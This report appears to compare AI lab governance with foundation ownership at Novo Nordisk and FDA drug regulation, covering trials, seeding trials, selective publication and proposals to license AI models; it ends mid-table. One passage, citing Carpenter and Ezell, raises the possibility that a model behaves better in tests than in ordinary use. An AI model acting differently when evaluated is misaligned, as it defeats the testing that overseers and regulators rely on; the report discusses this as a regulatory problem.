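In October 2025 the foundation and the company's board disagreed about how many new members the board needed. The board wanted to add a few people with particular skills and otherwise keep continuity (Novo Nordisk, 2025), while the foundation wanted a much larger change. The chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors said they would leave. Nordic Life Science's *Novo Nordisk Board Members leave* (2025) lists the five who stayed, four of them elected by employees.

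At a shareholders' meeting on November 14, the foundation used its votes to elect its own chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, as chair of Novo Nordisk. Sørensen had run the company from 2000 to 2016. BNN Bloomberg's *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair* (2025) reported that some investors objected to the concentration of power, but the foundation had 77% of the votes and didn't need their support. Lund told the meeting that he and the foundation had been unable to agree on "governance principles" or the board's membership.

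The Novo Nordisk Foundation's example shows that a charitable owner can replace most of a very large company's board and make the change last, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit couldn't make Altman's dismissal last a week. Unlike OpenAI's directors, the foundation had an experienced replacement ready, and it was removing directors rather than a popular chief executive. Novo Nordisk's scientists also had no obvious rival that held a licence to their employer's technology and was offering to hire them all.

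The most important difference is probably that the dispute at Novo Nordisk was about commercial performance. The company had been losing ground to its American competitor Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and Sørensen thought the old board had been too slow to react. The foundation stepped in to make the company compete better, which most other shareholders also wanted, even if they disliked the method. Nobody has seen whether the foundation could force the company to give up a large profit for the sake of patients, or whether staff and investors would accept that.

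Sørensen planned to stay for two to three years and told investors that the arrangement was "not at all" how the foundation wanted to govern in future, according to BioSpace's *Novo foundation replaces pharma's board revealing deep divisions over leadership*. While he chairs both the foundation and the company, Novo Nordisk has a version of OpenAI's problem with shared directors, because the person who should judge the company's board on the foundation's behalf also runs that board.

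| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Novo Nordisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body meant to protect the mission | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Novo Nordisk Foundation |
| Its economic stake | 26% at the recapitalization | None | 28.05% |
| Directors it can choose | All | Four of seven | All except those elected by employees |
| Who else has formal control | Nobody, on most matters | The founders, with 50.1% of general votes | Nobody, on most matters |
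| Best-known use of its power | Dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned after five days | Appointing directors | Replaced most of the board in 2025 |

### Studies of foundation-owned companies

Novo Nordisk is one of many Danish companies that foundations own or control. Others include the brewer Carlsberg and the drug companies Lundbeck and LEO Pharma. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied these companies since the 1990s.

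*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned Danish companies with companies with other kinds of owner. The foundations kept their companies for longer. The foundation-owned companies changed managers less often, borrowed less, survived longer and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour that combined financing, investment and employment. Supporters of foundation ownership often quote a finding from this line of research that around 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with around 10% of other companies.

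In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Thomsen and Rose (2004) found that, among companies listed on the Copenhagen stock exchange, those owned by foundations were no less profitable than the others. Economists might have expected them to do worse, because nobody at a foundation profits personally from making managers work harder.

*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) followed foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. The companies were more profitable when the foundation was more distant from their management. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance leads a foundation's board to look at the company much as an outside investor would. This is a reason for OpenAI's nonprofit and its company to share fewer directors, though critics of OpenAI may have a different reason in mind. The study did not measure whether distance also made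 companies more faithful to a charitable purpose.

### Why these comparisons can mislead

Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded. Companies that fail in their first ten years rarely become foundation-owned, so foundation-owned companies start out stronger as a group than ordinary ones. This selection effect comes from how companies entered the group, not from what the owner did afterwards. Researchers can reduce it by comparing companies of the same age, size and industry, but they can't easily match the founders' character. A founder who is willing to give a company away may also have managed it unusually patiently.

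Some of the gap between the 60% and 10% survival rates may also reflect a rule against selling. Many foundations have a duty to keep their company, while ordinary shareholders will sell to a buyer who offers enough. If a competitor buys a healthy family firm and merges it into its own business, the firm disappears from the register even though its factory and staff carry on.

Research spending depends heavily on the industry. Suppose drug companies spend 15% of their sales on research and brewers spend 1%, whoever owns them. If foundations own one drug company and one brewer with equal sales, their companies spend 8% on average. If families own two brewers, their companies spend 1%. The foundations' companies spend eight times as large a share of sales on research, but only because of the industries they are in. Danish foundations own several drug companies, so a simple comparison of averages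 would mislead in the same way.

The harder problem in applying these studies to AI is that a company can last for a century, earn steady profits and do a great deal of research without serving the public any better than its competitors. Carlsberg's foundation pays for scientific research out of beer profits, and these grants benefit the public even if the brewery behaves like any other. Much of the good the Novo Nordisk Foundation does also comes from giving money away.

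OpenAI's and Anthropic's missions concern how they build AI, and no grant can make up for releasing a dangerous model. The Danish evidence makes it more believable that a charity could keep control of an AI company for decades without ruining it. To learn whether such control changes what a company does, researchers would need to compare foundation-owned companies with their competitors on decisions that help or harm the public. For instance, they could check whether foundation-owned drug companies spend more than similar competitors on diseases whose patients can't pay, or charge less for the same kind of medicine.

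## How medicine separates research from sale

Drug companies combine research and commerce too. The same company may discover a molecule, test it on patients and then advertise it to doctors. American law requires people outside the company to make decisions between these stages, but it doesn't make the company split the work between separate firms or budgets.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this system approval regulation. A company must test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs in the United States, usually wants stronger evidence than a company would need to convince itself, so companies run more tests than they otherwise would. Carpenter and Ezell note that these experiments, rather than the FDA's decision, account for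 most of the cost. Benamouzig and Carpenter, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, write that the need for authorisation before a sale "underpins a vast system of global experiment".

Even a profitable drug company has a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA. Drugs tend to earn the most when they are new, so the company's future income depends on approvals it doesn't have yet.

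### Research and practice in the Belmont Report

Doctors also mix research with their ordinary work, and American medical ethics has a standard way of telling the two apart. It comes from the Belmont Report, which a government commission wrote after the Tuskegee scandal, in which government researchers had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The 1979 report defines practice as treatment designed solely to help a particular patient, with a reasonable expectation that it will work. Research is designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and it usually follows a written plan.

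A doctor who doubles one patient's dose because the usual dose isn't helping is practising medicine, even if the higher dose is unusual. If the doctor picks 20 of 40 patients at random and doubles their dose to find out which dose works better, that is research, though the pills may be identical in both cases.

The commission knew that research and practice often happen together. Its general rule was that if any part of an activity is research, the activity should go through review to protect the people involved. Under this rule, a hospital can combine research with treatment, but the treatment doesn't exempt the activity from review.

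Belmont's test depends on the doctor's purpose, which can be hard to prove. The FDA's rules depend less on purpose. The eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* defines an experiment as any use of a drug except the use of a marketed drug "in the course of medical practice". A company therefore can't avoid the rules by describing its use of an unapproved drug as treatment. It can sometimes supply such a drug to seriously ill patients outside a trial, but only with the FDA's permission.

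### One drug from the laboratory to the pharmacy

Suppose a company finds a molecule that might prevent migraines. It can study the molecule in test tubes and laboratory animals without asking the FDA for permission, although the safety studies it later relies on should meet federal laboratory standards. If the results are poor, the company can drop the molecule and the FDA may never hear of it.

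Before giving the drug to a person, the company must file an investigational new drug application (IND), which contains the animal results, the manufacturing details, the plans for the human studies and any earlier data from people. The company must also identify who evaluated the animal results and concluded that a human trial would be reasonably safe. The FDA then has 30 days to review the file, and if it doesn't object, the IND takes effect. Studies that would enrol people without their consent, as some emergency research does, can't begin without the FDA's written authorisation.

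If the FDA objects, it can impose a clinical hold, which stops the trial until the company fixes the problem. Reasons for a hold include unreasonable risk, unqualified investigators or misleading information for volunteers. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, holds are rare, and the agency more often sends comments to improve a trial. The FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions* explains that the agency can also stop a trial already under way, for example after new safety reports.

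The company also needs approval from an institutional review board, an ethics committee that can refuse a study even if the FDA has no objection. The board must have at least five members, including someone who isn't a scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. It checks that the risks are reasonable and that volunteers will give informed consent. Researchers must tell volunteers that they are joining a study, what it is for, what could go wrong, and that they can leave at any time. The board's independence is limited, though, because it may be a commercial service that the drug company pays.

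Human trials then normally go through three phases. The participant numbers and success rates below are the FDA's.

| Stage | People who take part | Drugs that move on | What the FDA can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | About 70% | Stop the trial if it is too risky |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | About 33% | Stop the trial if it is too risky or badly designed |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 25% to 30% | Stop the trial if it is too risky or badly designed |
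| Application to sell | None | Not stated | Refuse approval or ask for more evidence |
| After approval | Several thousand in a Phase 4 study | Not applicable | Require studies, change the label or withdraw the drug |

Phase 1 usually tests the drug on healthy volunteers to learn how much the body can tolerate. In Phase 2, researchers give it to migraine patients, looking for common side effects and early signs that it works. Phase 3 is meant to show whether it works. By the FDA's figures, of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1, about 70 reach Phase 2, 23 reach Phase 3, and six or seven get past Phase 3. Companies probably abandon many of the others themselves because they learn from the trials that the drugs would fail.

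The trials get larger partly because rare harms are hard to find. Suppose the migraine drug seriously damages the liver of one patient in 1,000. If n people take it, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 4% with 40 people in Phase 1, 18% with 200 in Phase 2 and 78% with 1,500 in Phase 3. Even then, researchers might see only one case and not know whether the drug caused it.

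In the later phases of testing, the company must submit any significant increase in participants or any increase in dose to the FDA and get the ethics board's approval before making the change. If participants are in immediate danger, it can change the plan first and report afterwards.

After Phase 3, the company files a new drug application with all its animal and human data and a description of how it makes the drug. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review (Hemophilia Federation of America, *What is a Drug, as Defined by the FDA?*). According to its website, the FDA asks for adequate data from two large, controlled trials, although a newer initiative aims to rely on a single trial (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

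### Monitoring after approval

The FDA continues to collect reports of harm once a drug is on sale, and it can make further research a condition of approval. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes how the required research fell short for Tavneos, a treatment for some rare autoimmune diseases. The FDA approved the drug in 2021, although some of its own experts had objected that the safety data were limited, and required the manufacturer to do a safety study of 300 patients. By autumn 2025 the study had enrolled 21. Meanwhile the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused, and in April 2026 it proposed to withdraw the approval.

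Tavneos may not be typical. RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 article from a professional society for regulatory staff, reports research that found companies had completed their required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten drugs. A study can finish years late and still count as complete, so this doesn't contradict Hilzenrath, who found many studies behind schedule. The FDA has less leverage after approval than before, because a late study no longer holds up sales of the drug.

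### Promotion and charging before approval

While a drug is in trials, the IND rules forbid the company to promote it as safe or effective for the use under study. The company may publish its findings and discuss them with journalists, because the rules protect the exchange of scientific information, but it may not sell the drug commercially or test the market for it. OpenAI's "research preview" of ChatGPT was both a study and a consumer launch, a combination these rules would not allow for a drug.

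A company might try to get around this by keeping a popular drug in trials for years. The rules therefore also forbid it to "unduly prolong" an investigation once the results seem good enough to support an application for approval.

A company needs the FDA's written permission to charge trial participants for an experimental drug. It must show that the drug could have a significant advantage over existing treatments, that the trial would produce essential data, and that the drug costs so much that the trial couldn't go ahead without charging. Even then, it can recover only the direct costs of supplying the drug, and an independent accountant must approve the calculation.

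Suppose the migraine drug costs $300 per patient to make and ship, and the company has spent $200 million on research. With permission, it could charge each participant up to $300, but nothing towards the $200 million. A drug company that wants to charge participants must therefore separate supply costs from research costs under a rule it didn't write. AI companies have more freedom to decide how to divide these costs in their accounts.

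### What the public can see

Since 2007, federal law has required companies to register many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, and to report the results there. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, companies must register these trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and report summary results within 12 months of finishing the main data collection. Registering a trial near the start makes it harder to hide a failure later, or to change what the trial was supposed to measure.

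The law has large gaps. It doesn't apply to Phase 1 trials, which include the first tests of a drug on people. The website listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, most of them fell outside the law's requirements. A company can also get extra time to report results for a product the FDA hasn't yet approved.

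Companies can keep their manufacturing methods and most of the IND file secret from the public, and they don't have to publish each patient's data. But the FDA sees the manufacturing details and can inspect the factory, so it can check the product even when the method is a trade secret. After it approves a drug, it publishes its own reviews of the trials.

Publishing information about drugs the FDA rejects is more controversial. The agency has begun releasing its letters explaining why it won't approve a drug in its current form. At a conference in June 2026, the lawyer Eva Temkin argued that releasing these letters for unapproved drugs broke the agency's own regulations, RAPS's *Expert* reported. The letters might be useful to competitors, but also to patients who had volunteered for the trials.

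### Trials run for marketing

Some companies have used clinical trials to sell drugs. In a seeding trial, a company claims to be studying a scientific question but mainly wants doctors to get used to prescribing its product. *Seeding Trials* (Sox and Rennie, 2008) describes how the company recruits hundreds of doctors, gives each of them the title of "investigator", and pays them for every patient they enrol. A few large medical centres could usually answer the same question more efficiently.

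The best-known example is ADVANTAGE, in which Merck compared its painkiller Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen, in people with osteoarthritis. Doctors began randomly assigning patients to the two drugs about two months before the FDA approved Vioxx in 1999. After three months, 5.9% of the Vioxx patients had stopped taking their drug, compared with 8.1% of those on naproxen. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

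In *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial*, Hill, Ross and colleagues (2008) studied internal Merck documents that had come out in lawsuits over Vioxx. They concluded that Merck's marketing division had designed the trial and handled its data, and that Merck had hidden the trial's marketing purpose from patients, doctors and ethics boards. One internal slide listed a goal of letting investigators get experience with Vioxx before and during its launch, according to NEJM Clinician. After the drug was approved, Merck closely tracked how often the investigators prescribed it and a competing drug.

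Hill and colleagues had worked as paid consultants to people suing Merck. *Bad seed?* (2008) explains that they searched about a million documents for terms such as "seeding trial" and "marketing", read about 2,000, and found about 100 relevant ones. This method is good at finding incriminating messages but could miss documents that make those messages look less damaging.

*Bad seed?* reports Jonathan Edelman of Merck as saying that the company's medical and scientific affairs staff, not its marketing department, had designed the ADVANTAGE trial. He said doctors still needed to know how well patients in ordinary practice would tolerate Vioxx. One employee had written that the trial might be a seeding study, "but let's not call it that". Edelman said she hadn't understood the term.

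Edelman accepted that the trial served a marketing purpose, and Hill accepted that its science was sound. But Edelman defined a seeding trial as one with no scientific benefit at all, and very few trials would meet that definition. Hill objected that Merck was already answering the question in other trials, and that patients might have refused to take part if they had known why Merck wanted them. The prescription tracking is hard to explain as science, because how often a doctor later prescribes a drug is not evidence of its effect on patients' stomachs.

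Merck began ADVANTAGE before Vioxx was approved, so the rules on investigational drugs applied to it. Those rules concern whether a trial is safe and well designed, and a marketing trial can be both.

### The Neurontin study

STEPS is a clearer case because its science was weaker. Parke-Davis ran the study in the 1990s on Neurontin, an epilepsy drug the FDA had already approved. The study had no control group, and doctors and patients knew which drug the patients were taking. *When Drug Marketing Masqueraded as Scientific Study*, in Psychiatric News, summarises what Joseph Ross of Yale and his colleagues found in the company's documents.

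| | ADVANTAGE | STEPS |
|---|---|---|
| Drug and company | Vioxx (Merck) | Neurontin (Parke-Davis) |
| When it began | About two months before approval | After approval |
| Comparison group | Patients on naproxen | None |
| Investigators | 600 | 772 |
| Patients | 5,557 | 2,759 |
| Patients per investigator | 9.3 | 3.6 |

The consent form for STEPS described a study of safety and tolerability and didn't mention marketing. Parke-Davis monitored the investigators' prescriptions during and after the study without telling them. In June 1996 its epilepsy marketing team reported in a memo that these doctors were prescribing more Neurontin. The company had not yet released any trial results that could have persuaded them. Like Hill and colleagues, the researchers who exposed STEPS had consulted in litigation against the manufacturer, as MDedge notes.

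A company can study a drug that is already on sale without an IND if the study won't support a new use or a significant change in the label or advertising, and won't significantly increase the risk. An ethics board must still review the study, and may be the only outside body that looks at the plan before patients enrol.

Sox and Rennie think ethics boards should focus less on a company's motives, which it can hide, and more on whether doctors already know the answer to the trial's question. Their warning signs include the lack of a control group, far more patients than the question needs, and a short study of a long-term disease. STEPS had no control group and ADVANTAGE was a three-month study of a chronic illness, but none of these signs is proof. They also suggest that boards ask the company directly, "Is this a seeding trial?" A company would hesitate to lie because its emails might come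 out later.

Nobody knows how common these trials are. *Characterisation of trials where marketing purposes have been influential in study design* found few documented examples, and most known ones have come to light through lawsuits. In Norway, about 400 family doctors each enrolled a handful of patients in a trial of the stomach drug esomeprazole. *Clinical drug trials in general practice* found that this trial had many features of a seeding trial, but had no internal documents to confirm the company's purpose. *Marketing trials, marketing tricks* argues that the difference between marketing trials and ordinary ones is a matter of degree, because commercial plans also influence which ordinary trials a company runs and how it designs them.

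### Antidepressant trials missing from the journals

A company can also run an honest trial and then not publish the result. Outsiders usually can't measure how often this happens, because they don't know which trials are missing. The psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues could measure it for antidepressants because a company seeking approval for a drug has to give the FDA the results of all its Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials, including the failures. They compared the FDA's reviews with what the companies had published in medical journals.

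A 2008 study covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. About half the trials were positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat a placebo on the measure chosen in advance. According to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, companies had published all but one of the positive trials. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that they had left 23 trials unpublished. They had published others in a way that made a failure look like a success.

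Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four newer drugs, approved between 2008 and 2013 and tested in 30 trials with 13,747 patients. The effect sizes in the table measure how much more patients improved on the drug than on a placebo. An effect of 0.3 is three-tenths of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much patients' results vary.

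| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Negative trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Exaggeration in the journals | 32% | 21% |

For the newer drugs, all 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 negative ones, seven appeared accurately and six didn't appear. The other two appeared only in a combined analysis, which used a different method for patients who dropped out and reported a positive result. A doctor who searched the journals would have found 22 accurately reported trials, 15 of them (68%) positive, while the FDA knew that only half of all 30 trials were positive.

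The improvement is real, but its size is uncertain. When Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the gap between the journals and the FDA's data disappeared for the newer drugs. But that calculation is biased towards successful results, because the FDA approves the doses that worked. Turner and colleagues found no selective reporting for the two newest drugs, and suggest that the registration laws probably played a major part in the improvement. However, lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have changed companies' behaviour even without those laws.

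### Companies that still don't report results

The 2007 law has not made reporting universal. The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the reporting rules had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. It had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Some of these trials had public funding, so the failure to report isn't only a commercial problem.

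The FDA can fine an offender up to $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for not reporting one trial's results. But RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* found no record of any such fine in the previous five years. The FDA has since gone further than reminders in a few cases. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reports that the agency sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October. A company that expects a failed trial to embarrass it may reasonably guess that the FDA won't fine it for withholding the results.

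Medicine's experience supports a limited case for outside checks. They didn't remove the commercial motive from Merck's trial or stop antidepressant makers from leaving failed trials unpublished. But the FDA had the full results when it decided whether to approve those antidepressants, even while doctors were reading a selection that made the drugs look better. Turner's group later used the FDA's files to measure the difference. The FDA and ethics boards can also stop a trial or a sale, although they can miss a problem that a company conceals.

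### Facebook's experiment on its users

The two main sets of American rules on human subjects usually don't cover a technology company that uses its own money to test a social network or chatbot on its users. The Common Rule applies to research that federal agencies conduct or fund, though many universities follow it more widely. The FDA's rules apply to tests of drugs, medical devices and the other products it regulates. Maryland is unusual in extending the federal rules to all research on people in the state, whoever pays for it.

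NIH's *Research Involving Super Intelligence*, which uses the federal government's new term for AI, explains that an AI system for diagnosing disease may count as a medical device. Its developers may then need an ethics review even to train it on patient data with the names removed, although they could test a shopping assistant on millions of people without one.

In January 2012, Facebook spent a week changing what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds. It hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another, and compared both with users whose feeds had lost posts at random. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive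 words and slightly more negative ones, and those who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The differences were at most about one word in a thousand.

Facebook hadn't told these users about the experiment or given them a way to leave it. The paper treated their acceptance of the site's data policy as informed consent. Hancock worked at Cornell University, but Cornell's ethics board decided it didn't need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern about the lack of consent, but accepted that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the Common Rule.

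Facebook's study was plainly research under the Belmont definition, since it tested a hypothesis and added to general knowledge. It was also product work. Kramer later said Facebook had wanted to know whether friends' happy posts made people feel left out, and whether gloomy ones drove them away from the site.

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer has defended experiments like Facebook's. Companies change their products all the time, and a company that tries a change on some users may discover that it is harmful, while a company that imposes it on everyone learns much less. An ethics board might well have approved Facebook's study, perhaps even without individual consent, because the risk to each person was small. These are good reasons to allow such experiments, but they aren't reasons for the company alone to judge them.

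Later in 2014 Facebook introduced a review process for sensitive research, in which its own employees made the decisions. Outsiders knew about the 2012 experiment only because Facebook had published it. Companies that watched the reaction had a good reason not to publish their next experiments.

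## Whether drug-style regulation would suit AI labs

The FDA's system combines required testing with a regulator's veto, while other rules often have only one of the two. Carpenter and Ezell cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since repealed, which required developers to report certain test results but gave officials no power to block a model.

An example shows why the veto and the testing rule matter together. Suppose a lab tests a new model for one dangerous failure and sees none in 300 runs. If the runs are independent, the lab can be 95% confident that the failure happens in fewer than about 1 in 100 runs, and it is satisfied with that. The regulator wants a rate below 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with the same confidence. With only a veto, the regulator could refuse the model but would have to judge it from the lab's 300 runs. With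 only a testing rule, the lab would have to do 3,000 runs but could release the model even if it failed 20 of them. With both, the lab has to do the longer test and the model has to pass it.

Because a company needs the regulator's decision, the regulator can also specify how the company does its tests. Carpenter and Ezell write that a good reputation with the regulator can shorten a review and improve the chance of approval. The incentive to earn that reputation might be stronger for AI labs than for drug companies, since a lab that releases several models a year would need another review within months.

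### How AI compares on six conditions

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell listed six conditions that help approval regulation work for drugs. They expected the fit with AI to change as the industry and the law developed.

The regulator first has to know what it is approving. Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule. A trained model's weights are just as exact, but a company or its customers can change what the model does by training it a little more or putting different software around it, so a report of harm from one version may reveal little about the next. Kwon and Casper think internal models are especially hard to define, because staff also keep connecting them to other systems. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies must reassess the most capable models after a "material" change, but they decide which changes are material.

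The FDA has the same difficulty with AI in medicine. KFF's *FDA Regulation and the Dynamic Nature of AI* (2026) describes the agency applying a 1976 framework for medical devices to a technology that learns and changes. In October 2026 the FDA was still collecting comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper includes the idea of ranking devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports. A regulator of AI labs could similarly require a new review when a model gains more independence, such as permission to start training runs, instead of whenever its weights change.

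AI best fits the second condition, that the firms be identifiable. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, and they are well known. Many more businesses build products on these models. They choose some of the safeguards but know less about the model than its developer does, so a regulator that dealt only with developers would miss part of the risk.

AI fits the third condition, tests that measure risk, least well. Drug researchers know to look for liver damage, and they know how to measure it and what usually follows. Carpenter and Ezell write that experts can list some AI harms but can't assign them a probability, and that nobody has yet imagined others. Red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, mostly finds the kinds of flaw they thought to look for. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis,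 which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Even a good test result can be hard to interpret. A model that fails one task in 1,000 will fail 10,000 times a day if customers give it 10 million daily tasks. Carpenter and Ezell consider it possible that a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, in which case 3,000 test runs without a failure wouldn't show that its failure rate in use is even that low.

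Fourth, the regulator must be able to see that testing has happened. A drug trial involves hospitals, ethics boards and patients, while a lab can test a model without anyone outside knowing. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation models to test before release since 2024. They do so voluntarily, and even legal duties need enforcement. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, they point out, but AI has no comparable workforce.

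A regulator would need to see development too. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that the companies supplying them could notice a large run and report it. But final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024, and a supplier couldn't easily tell whether the rest was going to harmless experiments or to staff using a powerful unreleased model. An American regulator would also see little of the training done in other countries.

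The last condition is an industry and a society that support the regulator. Having few frontier labs helps, and the largest have safety staff who could deal with officials. But drug regulation also relies on doctors who control prescriptions and insurers who refuse to pay for unapproved treatments, whereas anyone can subscribe to a chatbot.

New laws could fill many of these gaps, especially in the visibility of testing and development. But they couldn't supply reliable tests for catastrophic risk, and Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of such tests perhaps the greatest obstacle.

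### The case for approval before training

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) compares the state of AI to the period just before that disaster. Some US states have since passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, but a lab still doesn't need a licence to train a model.

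Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop proposed a licensing system modelled on the FDA in *Safe Before Sale* (2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain. Carpenter and Ezell cite them for two arguments. The first is that regulators may need to approve what businesses do with a model as well as the developer's own work. The second is that catastrophic risks may justify starting with strict rules, rather than starting with light ones and learning from mistakes, because society might not recover from the worst mistakes.

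In 2024, the AI Now Institute published another proposal, *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, by Anna Lenhart and Sarah Myers West. Mark and Scher (2025) cite it in *Governing AI R&D* for the idea that the FDA is a model for controlling development in stages. They argue that if developers had to deal with regulators at every stage, fewer new risks would come to light only after approval.

Salvador's scheme is the most detailed of these, and it borrows more from aircraft certification than from drug regulation. It would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

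- Before training, the developer would need an authorisation. It would have to describe the model, predict how its abilities would grow and show that its security was adequate.
- During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one.
- After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check them. A model that passed would get a document stating how the developer could deploy it and what monitoring must continue.

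Requiring approval before training an AI model makes more sense than requiring it before developing a drug. A drug that fails its trials can go unused and is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model, whether or not its developer meant to release it. Salvador would therefore check a lab's security before it trains a model.

Salvador cites the impressive safety record of American commercial aviation, which had two deaths between 2010 and mid-2024, at more than ten million flights a year. Aircraft engineers know what makes a wing fail, but Salvador accepts that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements for a safe AI model, or reliable experiments for each one. He urges researchers to start developing both. The proposal is therefore better as a plan for a future regulator than as something Congress could put into effect now.

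### Delay, large companies and political control

The FDA's experts take six to ten months to review a drug application, according to Salvador. If AI models needed a review that long only before release, lab staff could keep using them internally in the meantime, and the gap between labs' internal and public models, which METR estimated at two months, would grow. Delay also hurts people who would have benefited from a model. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly designed rules for medical AI could keep useful tools from patients.

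Mark and Scher think ordinary federal rulemaking may be too slow for AI, because a testing standard could be out of date by the time it took effect. Congress could let an agency update technical standards quickly, but that would give officials more discretion, which worries other critics.

Approval could also protect the largest companies from competition. If each application cost $20 million, that would be 0.4% of what OpenAI spent on R&D computing in 2024 but 14% of what the smaller Chinese developer MiniMax spent in a year. A computing threshold would exempt many small developers, but Salvador doubts that computing is a good enough guide to which models are safe. Carpenter and Ezell think approval regulation is easier to run when an industry has few firms, so there is a trade-off between competition and ease of regulation.

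Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter 2024), an early draft of the argument, left open how serious this would be for AI. One reason to worry is that labs would know far more about their models than officials did. Salvador's aviation figures leave out two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration had certified the plane after letting Boeing employees do much of the checking.

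The James Madison Institute has the opposite fear, that politicians would use a veto over AI models as a weapon. An agency can be both too weak with companies and too obedient to a president, so protecting it from one danger doesn't remove the other.

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, suggest licensing private regulators. The government would set the required results, and companies would have to hire a licensed regulator. These regulators would compete to find the best technical methods, which could help with the government's shortage of expertise. But regulators that depend on labs for their income have a reason to please them, much like the commercial ethics boards that drug companies pay. Hadfield and Clark would have the government audit the private regulators against the required results, but this again requires officials who can measure AI risks. Clark works at Anthropic,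 which such a system would regulate.

### What the First Amendment would allow

American free-speech law treats restrictions on a model differently from restrictions on research about it. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but probably not model weights, which are instructions to a machine.

They rely partly on a 1990s case about Snuffle, an encryption program. Its author, Bernstein, argued that he shouldn't need a government licence to publish it, and a district court agreed that the software was speech. An appeals court later distinguished code that people can read from code meant only for computers. The case never reached the Supreme Court and isn't binding, so how far the First Amendment covers software remains unsettled.

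On this analysis, Congress could probably require approval before a company released a model, provided the law had clear standards and procedural safeguards. Classifying research findings as secret would be much harder to defend, because courts presume that a ban on publication is unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A licensing law could therefore block the release of a dangerous model more easily than the publication of its training method, so it would be a poor way to stop others from using that method to build the same model.

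Mark and Scher favour strict controls, and a court might give more weight than they do to the argument that a language model's function is to produce speech. They are probably right that approval regulation needs a new act of Congress. Just Security also argues that it does, unless an existing law already gives the president the power.

### Permits for pathogens, chemicals and pesticides

Some American rules apply to dangerous products well before anyone sells them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) looked at several industries for lessons about AI models used inside companies. They concentrated on three where an accident could spread quickly and be hard to undo.

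| Product | Activity | What the company or laboratory must do first |
|---|---|---|
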